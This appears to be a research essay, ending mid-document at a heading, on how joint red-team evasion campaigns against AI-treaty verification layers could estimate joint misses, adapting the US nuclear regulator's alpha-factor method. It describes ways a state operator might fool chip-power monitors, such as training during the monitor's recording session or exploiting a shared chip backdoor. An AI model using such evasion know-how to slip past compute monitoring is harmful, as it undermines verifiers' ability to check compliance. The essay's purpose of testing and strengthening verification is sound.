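# Using Joint Red-Team Evasion Exercises to Estimate Dependence Between AI Verification Layers

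## Why joint misses matter and why evidence about them is scarce

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the size of training runs, or require safety tests before anyone deploys a powerful model. States would sign such an agreement more readily if they could check that the other parties were complying. Many proposals for this checking, called verification, use several methods so that one may catch a violation that another misses. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of nuclear material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

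How much protection a stack of verification layers gives depends on how often one evasion defeats several layers at once. AI agreements have no operating record from which to measure this, but a joint red-team evasion exercise could supply some of the missing evidence. A red team is a group of experts who play the cheating party. In an evasion campaign, the team makes a planned series of attempts, called trials, to get a violation past several layers together. For each trial, the organisers record which layers detected the violation.

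### What a verification layer is

The term "layer" comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's setting, a state or company, called the Prover, must show its compliance to a Verifier. The Prover declares which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it ran on them. The Verifier must then establish that the declared work took place as described, that this work obeys the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms, one for each of these four tasks, that could by itself check compliance from end to end.

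That is a demanding standard. Satellite images may help to find a hidden data centre, but they cannot show what the chips inside it computed, so Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement and not as a layer. Six candidates meet the standard, at least on paper:

- security features built into the AI chips;
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw;
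- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews of personnel;
- national intelligence activities.

In the on-chip layer, each chip starts only with approved system software, which signs a record of every job with a secret key held in the hardware. The Verifier reads these records. To deal with hidden clusters, the chips could also block work that breaks the rules.

The sensor layer measures the chips from outside because they are assumed to be untrustworthy. The Verifier re-runs random segments of the declared work on its own secured chips to check the claimed results, and uses the sensor readings to check that the declared jobs account for all the computing. Tracking chips from the factory to their destruction guards against the hidden clusters.

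A whistleblower programme is a single mechanism that serves all four tasks, and its strength depends on how many people would have to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini.

Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as "largely independent". They reached that judgement by reasoning about the layers' designs, drawing on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. The judgement is plausible because the layers rest on quite different assumptions, but they did not measure how often the layers fail together.

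### Independence and the joint miss

A layer misses when it fails to detect the violation in a trial. A joint miss is a trial in which every layer under study misses. Two layers are independent if a miss by one does not change the other's chance of missing. The probability that both miss is then the product of their individual miss probabilities.

In this invented example, two layers, A and B, each miss 10% of violations. If the layers are independent, they jointly miss 1% (10% of 10%). If they always miss the same violations, they jointly miss 10%. If they are partly dependent, the joint miss rate might be 5%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 violations.

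| Case | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both detect | Chance that B misses, given that A missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 10% |
| Dependent | 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 | 50% |
| Always together | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100% |

Layer A alone would let 100 violations through. Adding layer B cuts that to 10 in the independent case and 50 in the dependent case, but if the layers always miss the same violations, adding B stops none of the 100. A laboratory that tested each layer separately would report a 10% miss rate for each in all three cases. More or better tests of single layers would not distinguish these cases, so the laboratory has to test both layers on the same violations.

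Dependence between layers matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, work through the arithmetic for techniques meant to keep AI systems safe, a different subject with the same structure. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but once in ten cases if their failures were perfectly correlated, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. In a comparison that is also theoretical, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions under which techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions.

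Dependence usually has a concrete source. A common cause is a single condition, such as a corrupted data source, that makes several layers miss together. Even an infrequent one can do damage. Suppose a common cause is present in 4.7% of violations and makes both layers miss whenever it is present, and that otherwise each layer independently misses 5.6% of the time. Each layer then still misses 10% overall, and the joint miss rate is 5%, as in the dependent case above. Of the 50 joint misses in 1,000 violations, about 47 come from the common cause and only 3 from unrelated misses that coincide.

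### What could link the layers

A shared hardware supplier is the most obvious possible cause of joint misses. On-chip verification relies on chips whose designers and manufacturers the Verifier may not trust. The Verifier can reduce this problem by having taps and sensors made elsewhere, but loses that advantage if the same supplier makes both. The advantage is also smaller if the Verifier re-runs declared work on the same kind of chip that the Prover uses, since, as Baker and colleagues warn, a backdoor in that chip could compromise the re-run as well. The problem is hard to solve by inspecting the hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique for checking chip design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

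Shared declarations can link network taps and sensors when both layers calibrate against the same untrustworthy material. A false declaration does not link them by itself, because both layers are meant to catch it by comparing what they observe with what the Prover declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tests one such layer, a monitor that reads the current drawn by a single AI chip (a GPU) and raises an alarm when the current departs from earlier recordings of permitted work. With sound recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of monitoring. Kimpson then removed the chip's idle periods from the recordings used to teach the monitor what permitted work looks like, but kept them in the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms that might have warned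 the Verifier. An operator could deliberately cause the same silent failure by running training during the recording. If a second layer learned what permitted work looks like from the same session, it might well fail in the same trials, though nobody has tested that.

Layers that look separate may also depend on the same inspectors. Unless the on-chip security features are fully tamper-proof, someone must inspect a random sample of chips for tampering. Someone must also inspect a sample of the enclosures around taps and sensors. If one team does both jobs, a bribe, a gap in its training or a predictable schedule weakens both layers. A single insider, such as an engineer whose maintenance duties give access to the chips, taps and sensors, can have a similar effect.

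People can also push the dependence the other way. Baker and colleagues point out that defeating a technical layer takes accomplices, such as someone to find the hardware flaw or tamper with the chips. Each accomplice might talk, so an elaborate attack on the chips could make detection by a whistleblower programme more likely, and the joint miss rate in the running example could then fall below 1%. Reasoning about designs can suggest links in both directions, but it does not show how large they are or which is stronger.

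### How far the mechanisms have come

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. The exceptions were mostly long-established methods. Given access, inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, and whistleblower programmes and interviews have strong precedents. How well these methods would work against a determined state depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved.

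Several chip designers already offer or have announced one part of the on-chip layer, Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. The pilot was a real test, but it covered only one of the four tasks. The security record of such hardware is also mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technologies. They expected the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research had progressed substantially, and listed red teaming among the work still to do.

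Cankaya and colleagues have published a detailed design for a network tap, which so far exists only as a specification. The device would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world and record a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic that passes. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Sensors have produced the most measurements in 2026. Kimpson's monitor detected the 188 episodes with a median delay of three seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the test used one chip and one small model, and its five evasion strategies did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also summarises two other studies from the same year. Gargiulo and Kulp measured current from outside the chip and identified training with 97% accuracy, while Rahman and Tajdari used readings from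 the chip itself and reached 98%. Both detectors did much worse against some disguises that were new to them. In Gargiulo and Kulp's study, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test restored it to at least 98%. In Rahman and Tajdari's study, it fell to 43%.

The disguises behind those drops belong to the same family, which suggests that one evasion might weaken two different ways of monitoring a chip. This is perhaps the closest that published work comes to a hint of dependence. But the two teams worked separately, so nobody knows whether the attempts that got past one detector would also have got past the other.

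More practical experience may come from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking where exported chips are by timing their replies to trusted servers, and presents export enforcement as a chance to try out mechanisms that later AI agreements could use. Export enforcement does not yet use this check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), by US, Chinese and other researchers, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

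All of this testing examined one mechanism at a time. Three searches of the arXiv preprint server and one news search found no published exercise that attacked two or more AI verification layers together. This result is provisional because the search was limited, did not cover the general web, and could not have found a classified exercise. The closest match was *AI Integrity* (2026), which urges the US government to fund periodic exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI systems at leading companies. The proposal is modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency red team simulated coordinated attacks on US military networks and critical infrastructure. However, it concerns the integrity of companies' AI systems, not treaty verification.

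### Reasoning without a record

Much of the evidence about joint misses will not appear even after an agreement is in force. When one layer catches a violation that another missed, the Verifier learns something about both. But if every layer misses the violation, which is the event that matters most, the record looks the same as it would under compliance. A staged trial avoids this problem because the red team knows that it committed the violation.

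However, staged trials are expensive and joint misses may be rare among them, so a campaign of realistic size will not settle the question by counting alone. Analysts usually use Bayesian methods to learn from so little data. The analyst starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible value of the unknown quantity before the new data come in. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each of those values. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability the analyst should assign to each value after seeing the result. The number of trials needed to settle the question depends on the prior and on the true rate of joint misses.

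In the running example, suppose an analyst considers the three cases equally probable. The red team then stages a violation that both layers miss. Given layer A's miss, the probability that layer B would also miss was 10% if the layers are independent, 50% in the dependent case and 100% if they always miss together. The posterior probabilities of the three cases are therefore about 6%, 31% and 63%. If layer B had caught the violation, they would have been about 64%, 36% and zero, because one such catch rules out layers that always miss together.

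A single trial changes the estimate a lot here because the prior was vague and allowed only three possibilities. With a firmer prior, the same trial would change it much less. The estimate for a system with no operating history therefore depends heavily on the prior, which has to come from other sources. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a milder version of this problem with safety equipment that seldom fails together, and its alpha-factor model combines a prior with the few failures that power plants have recorded.

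## How the US nuclear regulator updates common-cause estimates

Nuclear power plants install safety equipment in groups of two or more so that, for example, a second pump can take over when the first fails. A common cause, such as a faulty maintenance procedure, can disable both. Because such failures are rare at any one plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects failure records from all US commercial plants in one database, which it maintains with Idaho National Laboratory (INL). INL's analysts turn the pooled records into a prior and update it with the failures recorded for a particular kind of equipment.

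The updating step needs only the number of components that failed in each event, so it would work the same way with the number of verification layers that missed in each trial. The prior is harder to carry over because INL builds it from decades of real failures. INL's method for building it is still relevant here, since several of its choices affect the estimate more than one might expect.

### The alpha-factor model

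For a group of two identical pumps, a failure event is any occasion on which at least one pump fails. An alpha factor is the long-run fraction of failure events in which a given number of components fail. Here, α₁ is the fraction in which exactly one pump fails, and α₂ is the fraction in which both fail. The two add up to one, so there is only one unknown.

Suppose a plant records N failure events, of which n₁ disabled one pump and n₂ disabled both. If the events are independent of each other, the probability of that record is

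N! / (n₁! n₂!) × α₁^n₁ × α₂^n₂

This is the likelihood. Its factorials count the orders in which the events could have happened and do not depend on the alpha factors. The likelihood is highest when α₂ equals n₂/N, the observed fraction. This estimate is poor when data are sparse. For a plant with thirty single failures and no double ones, it would be zero, implying that double failures never happen.

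A prior prevents this. For two components the NRC's method uses a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

α₁^(s t₁ − 1) × α₂^(s t₂ − 1)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the prior means of the two alpha factors, and s is the prior weight. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents:

α₁^(n₁ + s t₁ − 1) × α₂^(n₂ + s t₂ − 1)

The result is another beta distribution, and the mean it gives for α₂ is (n₂ + s t₂) / (N + s).

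With three components there is a third alpha factor, α₃, for events that disable all three. The likelihood gains a factor α₃^n₃ and a matching n₃! in the denominator, which makes it a multinomial. The prior becomes a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to any number of fractions that add up to one. The exponents add as before, so for every number of failed components j:

posterior mean of αⱼ = (nⱼ + s tⱼ) / (N + s)

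Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023), in *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, interpret the Dirichlet prior as if the analyst had already observed s failure events, of which s tⱼ disabled exactly j components. New events add to those counts. The formula is a weighted average of the observed fraction, with weight N/(N + s), and the prior mean, with weight s/(N + s), so the two count equally when N equals s.

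The model records how many components failed, but not which ones. This is reasonable for identical pumps but less so for verification layers as different as on-chip checks and a whistleblower programme, because some pairs of layers may be much more likely than others to miss the same evasion.

### From fractions to failure rates

The alpha factor αⱼ is the fraction of a group's failure events in which exactly j components fail. It does not measure how often failures occur, so calculating the yearly rate of such events also requires λ, the group's total number of failure events a year. The rate is αⱼλ.

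Often the analyst knows a different quantity: the rate r at which each component fails, whatever the reason. Two components together fail 2r times a year. A single-failure event accounts for one of those failures and a double-failure event for two, so 2r = λ(α₁ + 2α₂). Solving for λ and multiplying by α₂ gives

rate of double failures = 2r α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂)

By the same reasoning, a group of three fails completely at a rate of 3r α₃ / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃).

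The formula also works with a probability of failure per demand. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two pumps fails to start on 1% of demands and α₂ is 2%. A common cause then disables both pumps on about 4 demands in 10,000, while unrelated failures would coincide on only about 1 in 10,000. Common causes therefore produce most failures of both pumps, even though only 2% of failure events are double failures.

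Dividing the rate of double failures by r gives 2α₂ / (α₁ + 2α₂), the probability that one component fails given that the other has. In the dependent case of the earlier two-layer example, 50 of the 150 miss events were joint misses, so α₂ is one third and the conditional miss probability is 50%, as before.

In the independent case, however, 10 of the 190 miss events were joint misses, so α₂ is about 5% even though nothing links the layers. Coincidence affects the nuclear figures less, because analysts count a common-cause failure only when they find a shared cause, and unrelated failures rarely happen together.

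### Building the generic prior

The NRC's generic prior is a single prior for all kinds of equipment. For years nobody published the procedure for making it. In *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (2021), Ma, Atwood and Schroeder reconstructed the procedure, largely from a 2010 white paper, and applied it to failures from 1997 to 2015.

For those years the database held 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. INL calls 56 of the common-cause events complete, meaning that a shared cause made every component in the group fail at the same time. The other 212 were partial because some components survived or were only degraded, the failures were spread out in time, or the shared cause was uncertain. INL records such doubtful cases as fractions of an event.

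The events came from groups of 2 to 16 components, but each group size needs its own alpha factors. Only 61 of the 268 events happened in groups of two. To use the rest, INL converts each event into what it would have looked like in a group of the desired size, a step called mapping.

Mapping an event down to a smaller group involves counting the smaller groups that could be drawn from the original one. One recorded event disabled two components in a group of four. If the group had consisted of two of those four, picked at random, both would have failed with probability 1/6, exactly one with probability 2/3 and neither with probability 1/6. The event therefore adds 1/6 of a double failure and 2/3 of a single failure to the record for groups of two.

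Mapping up requires an assumption about what would have happened to components that did not exist. INL assumes that the shared cause would have disabled each extra component with a fixed probability, ρ, which it sets at 0.5. An event that disabled both components in a group of two therefore counts as half a double failure and half a triple failure in a group of three.

INL treats complete events differently, because mapping them to groups of three would have added 27 invented complete events to the 12 real ones. It fits a curve to the share of common-cause events that are complete at each group size, then multiplies the fitted share by the number of common-cause events recorded at that size. For groups of two, the fitted share is 51% of 61 events, or about 31 complete events, compared with 34 recorded.

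Independent failures need scaling as well, because a smaller group has fewer components to fail. The average group size was 5.231, so INL multiplies the 7,493 independent failures by 2/5.231 to get the number for groups of two. The full count for groups of two is then:

| Source | Single failures | Double failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, scaled | 2,864.6 | – |
| Partial common-cause events, mapped | 115.6 | 31.2 |
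| Complete common-cause events, from the fitted curve | – | 31.1 |
| Total | 2,980.2 | 62.3 |

Double failures make up 62.3 of some 3,042 adjusted events, so the mean of α₂ is 2.05%.

### Why the prior weighs only 23 events

If INL had used these counts directly as the prior, the prior would have had a weight of about 3,042 events, and a few dozen new failures would hardly have changed the estimate. That would be too much confidence in an average over pumps, valves, generators and many other components.

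INL therefore uses a constrained noninformative prior, which keeps the mean found in the data but makes the distribution around it very wide. Zhang and colleagues give a simplified method for means below one half, in which the first parameter of the beta distribution is 0.5 and the second is chosen to match the mean. For a mean of 2.05%, this gives Beta(0.5, 23.9). INL's program, CalcPrior, gives nearly the same distribution, Beta(0.46853, 22.413).

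The two parameters add up to about 22.9, which is the prior weight. The prior therefore has the same effect as about 23 earlier failure events, of which slightly less than 0.5 were double failures. The prior's standard deviation is 2.9 percentage points, larger than its mean.

This weight is roughly 0.5 divided by the prior's mean, because the first parameter always stays near one half. It therefore does not measure how much evidence the prior is based on. INL's separate prior for pumps is based on 47 common-cause events instead of 268, yet its weight is 43 instead of 23 because double failures are rarer among pumps.

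In larger groups, no single Dirichlet distribution matches the ideal beta distribution for every alpha factor, so CalcPrior computes a compromise. Zhang and colleagues found that, for pumps in groups of eight, it had multiplied the counts by about 0.18, reducing them from 4,813 events to 875. They describe the basis for this adjustment as "unknown" and planned to replace it with a method that searches for the Dirichlet distribution closest to the desired means and variances. For the same pumps, that method gives a weight of 74. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but it takes almost twelve times as much new evidence to match the CalcPrior one.

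### Working an update

Suppose a plant records thirty new failure events in groups of two, and one of them is a double failure. The observed fraction is 3.3%. The updated estimate is

(1 + 0.46853) / (30 + 22.88) = 2.8%

The new data contribute 57% of the weight, slightly more than the prior. If INL had given the prior its full weight of 3,042 events, the estimate would have moved only from 2.05% to 2.06%. Under the actual prior, the estimate would have fallen to 0.9% if all thirty new events had been single failures. With one double failure among the thirty, the standard deviation is still 2.2 percentage points, so the estimate remains quite uncertain.

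The priors for groups of three and four components carry as much weight as about 59 and 93 observed events. The table shows how much thirty failure events would change the estimated fraction of failures that involve the whole group.

| Components in group | Prior weight | Prior mean | After 30 events, no total failure | After 30 events, one total failure | Share of weight from new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
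| 2 | 23 | 2.05% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 57% |
| 3 | 59 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 34% |
| 4 | 93 | 0.25% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 24% |

The prior for four components has four times the weight of the prior for two. Even so, one total failure multiplies the four-component estimate by four and the two-component estimate by less than one and a half, because the prior rate of total failure in a group of four is only one event in 400, far below one in thirty. Under a similar prior, one trial in an evasion campaign in which every layer missed would sharply raise the estimate of joint failure, while a run of trials without a joint miss would lower it by a small absolute amount.

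When a plant has almost no failures to report, the formula returns the prior nearly unchanged. For example, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates alpha factors for common-cause failures (CCFs) of the turbine-driven pumps that supply emergency cooling water in one type of reactor. Only five plants have two or more of these pumps, and between 2006 and 2020 those plants recorded no common-cause failures and at most one independent failure. The published estimates are therefore the same as the prior or close to it, but a reader who saw only the final numbers might mistake them for findings about these pumps.

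The first version of that estimate also mistakenly included plants with only one such pump, where a common-cause failure of two pumps could not have happened. Ma and Kvarfordt removed those plants in a revision. Counting trials in which only one layer was switched on would be the equivalent error in an evasion campaign.

### Weak points in the method

The mapping factor ρ is an assumed value that strongly affects the results. Earlier NRC guidance allowed values up to 0.85. INL judged this very conservative in its 2003 update and has used 0.5 since then. Ma and colleagues calculate that a double failure in a group of two, when mapped to a group of four, counts as 0.64 of a quadruple failure if ρ is 0.8, 0.25 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.04 if ρ is 0.2. They also found errors in the NRC's published mapping formulas. With ρ at 0.5, the old formula counts the same event as 0.25 of a double failure in the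 larger group instead of the correct 0.30.

A deeper objection to mapping up concerns ρ, which the procedure borrows from another model of common-cause failure, the binomial failure rate model. In that model, a shock disables each component independently with the same probability. Zhang and colleagues ask why analysts do not use that model throughout if it is reliable enough for mapping. Mapping down is easier to defend. The safest course for a verification campaign would be to avoid mapping by testing exactly the set of layers whose joint miss rate it aims to estimate.

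The curve for complete events is also unreliable where data are sparse. Plants recorded 2 complete failures in groups of four, but the curve estimates 10.8. That estimate makes up nearly three quarters of the count used to calculate α₄, the fraction of events in which all four components fail. The recorded events therefore influence α₄ much less than one would assume from the number of events in the database.

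Scaling the independent failures introduces another error, whose size is unknown. The database does not record the group size for an independent failure, so INL uses the average group size for common-cause events. Ma and colleagues say the right average is usually different. If it were 4 instead of 5.231, for example, the estimate of α₂ for groups of two would fall from 2.05% to about 1.6%.

Some of the uncertainty comes from how analysts interpret the failure reports. Two analysts check the coding of each event, a risk assessment specialist reviews the events and results for consistency, and experts from outside INL make a final review. Even so, Ma and colleagues say that identifying and describing a common-cause event still requires engineering judgement. Plant reports can often be read in more than one way, and analysts must make assumptions about what the equipment was supposed to be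 doing. An evasion campaign avoids some of this uncertainty because the organisers know what the violation was and can define in advance what counts as a detection.

Plants test the components in some groups all at once and stagger the tests in others. Ma and colleagues suspect that the two schemes produce different alpha factors, in which case mixing their data would give wrong estimates for both schemes.

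The most avoidable failure was a clerical error that lasted from the 2007 update through the 2015 update. INL's reports printed a new set of priors, but the software that calculated the estimates still contained the 2005 set. For groups of two, the 2005 prior had a mean α₂ of 4.06%, while the printed one had a mean of 2.57%. Estimates for rarely failing equipment stay close to the prior, so a reader who tried to reproduce them from the printed table would have got noticeably different results. Ma and colleagues discovered the mismatch when they compared the table inside the software with the published versions. The 2020 update uses the priors built from the 1997–2015 data.

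These problems affect the inputs to the updating formula, not the formula itself, which follows from the model. They get worse as the group gets larger. The estimate for two components is based on a reasonable number of real double failures, but for four or more it depends increasingly on ρ and the fitted curve.

### Priors by type of equipment

Different kinds of equipment fail together at rates too different for a generic prior to be a good starting point. Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure separately to five categories, using the same years of data. Reclassification and additions to the database may explain why they counted 269 events instead of 268.

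| Equipment | Common-cause events | Mean α₂ in groups of two |
|---|---|---|
| Strainers | 51 | 9.7% |
| Valves | 123 | 3.5% |
| Pumps | 47 | 1.1% |
| Other | 33 | 0.9% |
| Generators | 15 | 0.8% |
| All equipment (generic prior) | 268 | 2.05% |

The share of failure events in which two components fail together is about twelve times as high for strainers, which filter debris out of water, as for generators, perhaps because two strainers in the same water system are exposed to the same debris. The generic figure of 2.05% is a poor estimate for either component.

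The choice of prior changes the final estimates most for equipment with few failures of its own. Replacing the generic prior with the pump prior lowers α₂ by 10% for all motor-driven pumps that fail to start, and by 33% for the smaller set of such pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that component-specific priors should replace the generic one, and the differences are large enough to support that conclusion.

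In May 2024, the NRC's main estimates were still those from 2020, which use the generic prior. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates*, the web page that collects the official figures, listed them as current. It listed a second revision of the component-specific priors as supporting information.

Narrower categories leave fewer events for each estimate. Generators have only 15 common-cause events, and Zhang and colleagues warn against dividing the components too finely. Their curve for complete pump failures is based on two usable data points and implies about 11 complete failures, while plants recorded 9.

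### Priors by cause

The alpha-factor model is also limited when an inspector already knows why a component failed. Suppose one of two pumps has failed because of a design error, and the NRC wants to estimate the probability that the other would have failed too. The ordinary alpha factor averages over every cause in the database, including many unrelated to this failure, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

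A remedy is to estimate a separate set of alpha factors for each kind of cause. The NRC asked INL to study alternatives in 2014. The resulting study, Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, proposed such a causal alpha-factor model for assessing particular incidents. It has five groups of causes:

- faults inside the component, including wear;
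- design, manufacturing and construction errors;
- the environment, such as heat or debris;
- human error and bad procedures;
- other and unknown causes.

Estimates appear to differ substantially between cause groups. In Ma, Atwood and Schroeder's figures for groups of two components, α₂ is about 1.1% for faults inside the component and 0.45% for other and unknown causes. Both are well below the 2.05% for all causes combined, so at least one of the remaining cause groups must be above that. INL has since published cause-specific estimates alongside the ordinary ones.

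Applied to verification, the causal model would estimate how likely a second layer is to miss when the first missed for a specific reason, such as a compromised chip supplier. This is often the more useful estimate, because a Verifier who discovers how one layer was beaten will want to know which other layers to distrust.

But dividing 268 events among five causes and fifteen group sizes leaves many combinations with no complete failures, and some with no events. For environmental causes, the fitted curve gave negative probabilities of complete failure in the larger groups.

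Critics in the nuclear industry raise three objections to the causal model. Complex events often have several causes, but the model requires analysts to assign each event to one. Estimates for one group size still depend on extrapolation from others. The resulting distributions are also very broad, which limits what analysts can learn from the extra detail about a particular incident. The critics want to improve the model rather than abandon it, which seems right because it addresses a sound question but has little data behind it. A red team with a few dozen miss events could record the cause of each one, but would have far too few to estimate a separate alpha factor for every cause.

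## Recording an evasion campaign as data

Nuclear analysts reconstruct failures from reports written for other purposes, but the organisers of an evasion campaign can choose in advance what to record. Some of those choices are hard to undo. If they log only how many layers missed the evasion in each trial, for example, nobody can later work out which layers tend to miss the same evasions.

### What counts as one trial

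A trial starts when the red team commits a violation and ends at a deadline the organisers set beforehand. The violation must leave the traces a real one would. If the red team's software crashes before the forbidden training run begins, the layers have nothing to detect, so the attempt does not count. Every layer under study must also be running.

Each layer's operators should commit to a result before they learn the other layers' results. Otherwise an alarm from the network taps could prompt the on-chip team to recheck its records, and the two layers would agree only because their operators had talked. Real inspectors would share leads, so the organisers may also want to record what the operators conclude after sharing their results, but estimates of dependence should use the results they committed to beforehand.

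For each layer, the record needs the result, the time of any alarm and the reason the operators gave for it. After the campaign, the organisers can use the red team's log to add the cause of each miss. The campaign should also include periods of honest work, since a layer that raises an alarm every day would detect every violation and still be useless.

A campaign needs a rule for counting repeated attempts because the likelihood treats trials as independent. Suppose the red team finds a flaw in a chip that two layers rely on, exploits it ten times, and gets past both layers every time. The log would contain ten joint misses, but the red team would have found only one weakness, and fixing it beforehand would have prevented all ten.

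A simple rule is to group attempts by route, the set of weaknesses an attempt relies on, and give each route a total weight of one trial. If layer A misses in all ten attempts on a route and layer B misses in seven, the route counts as 0.7 of a joint miss and 0.3 of a miss by A alone. The organisers should decide which attempts share a route before they see the results. Two attempts that use different software can share a route if both depend on the same corrupted recording.

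This rule is strict, since repeating an attempt does show how reliably the route works. Survey statisticians have a less severe correction for people sampled in clusters, such as households. Applied here, n attempts with k on each route are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1)q)

independent trials, where q is the correlation between results on the same route. Thirty attempts spread evenly over six routes are worth thirty trials if q is zero and six if q is one. At a q of 0.8 they are worth about seven. A small campaign cannot estimate q well, so one trial per route is the safer default. If the organisers also publish every attempt, other analysts can apply a different rule.

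### Outcome patterns

With two layers, A and B, a trial can end in four ways: both miss, only A misses, only B misses, or both detect. With three layers, it can end in eight ways. The table shows an invented campaign of 100 trials against on-chip checks, network taps and a whistleblower programme.

| Layers that missed | Trials |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| On-chip checks only | 6 |
| Taps only | 5 |
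| Whistleblower programme only | 7 |
| On-chip checks and taps | 8 |
| On-chip checks and whistleblower programme | 1 |
| Taps and whistleblower programme | 0 |
| All three | 3 |

The alpha-factor model reduces these eight numbers to three. Of the 30 miss events, 18 involve one layer, 9 involve two and 3 involve all three, so the alpha factors are 60%, 30% and 10%.

The model relates these fractions to particular layers by assuming that the layers are interchangeable. For example, in their feasibility study of alternative models, Ma and colleagues give each pair among three similar pumps the same probability of failing together. They calculate this probability by dividing the number of double failures by the number of times the system had to start, and then by three, because there are three pairs.

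For the invented campaign, the assumption gives each pair of layers 3 of the 9 double misses. If a Verifier could afford only two layers, the model would predict 6 joint misses in 100 violations for any pair: 3 double misses plus the 3 violations that beat all three layers. The difference between pairs, which should decide which layers to buy, is missing from the model's predictions. In the campaign's record, on-chip checks and taps together let 11 violations through, while taps and the whistleblower programme let through only 3.

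The alternative is to put the Dirichlet distribution on the outcome patterns. The updating rule stays the same, except that each pattern has its own count and prior mean, and N is the number of trials instead of the number of miss events.

For example, a prior with the weight of ten trials might treat layers A and B as independent, with each missing 10% of violations. Forty trials might then produce 3 violations missed by both layers, 4 missed by A alone, 2 missed by B alone and 31 detected by both.

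| Pattern | Prior | Trials | Total | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.2% |
| Only A misses | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 | 9.8% |
| Only B misses | 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.8% |
| Both detect | 8.1 | 31 | 39.1 | 78.2% |

Adding rows gives the other estimates. Layer A misses 16% of violations and layer B misses 12%, so if the layers were independent, both would miss about 1.9%. The estimated joint miss rate is 6.2%, more than three times that. Layer A's misses total 8.0, and layer B also missed in 3.1 of those, so B's probability of missing a violation that A missed is 39%.

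This detail increases the number of quantities to estimate. For k layers there are 2ᵏ patterns, and because their probabilities add up to one, 2ᵏ − 1 of those probabilities are free to vary. The alpha-factor model needs only k numbers, including the overall frequency of miss events.

| Layers | Alpha-factor model | Outcome patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 |

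A campaign of a few dozen trials against all six layers proposed by Baker and colleagues would leave most patterns with no trials, so their estimates would come from the prior. The Dirichlet distribution also treats patterns as unrelated categories, so if on-chip checks and taps miss together because of a bad supplier, the estimated probability that all three layers miss falls slightly, although most people would raise it.

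It is therefore sensible to estimate patterns for at most two or three layers at a time. Analysts who prefer alpha factors should still record the patterns, because they can calculate alpha factors from patterns by addition but cannot recover the patterns from alpha factors.

### Trials in which every layer detects

Alpha factors are fractions of miss events, so a trial in which every layer detects the violation does not affect them. That suits a database of equipment failures. Ma and colleagues' formulas use the number of demands on a system to calculate the probability of a failure, but that number cancels out of the alpha factors. In an evasion campaign every trial is a demand, so the organisers know the number exactly and lose a lot of information by ignoring it.

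The three invented campaigns below have the same miss events and differ only in how many violations both layers detected.

| Trials | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Both detect | Miss rate of each layer | Joint misses expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 9,810 | 1% | 1 |

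In all three campaigns, α₂ is 10/190, or 5.3%. But in the campaign of 200 trials, each layer tends to catch what the other misses, and joint misses are only a fifth as common as expected by chance. In the campaign of 1,000, the layers are independent, and in the campaign of 10,000, joint misses are ten times as common as expected by chance. An analyst who had only the alpha factor could not tell these cases apart.

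### Separating chance from a common cause

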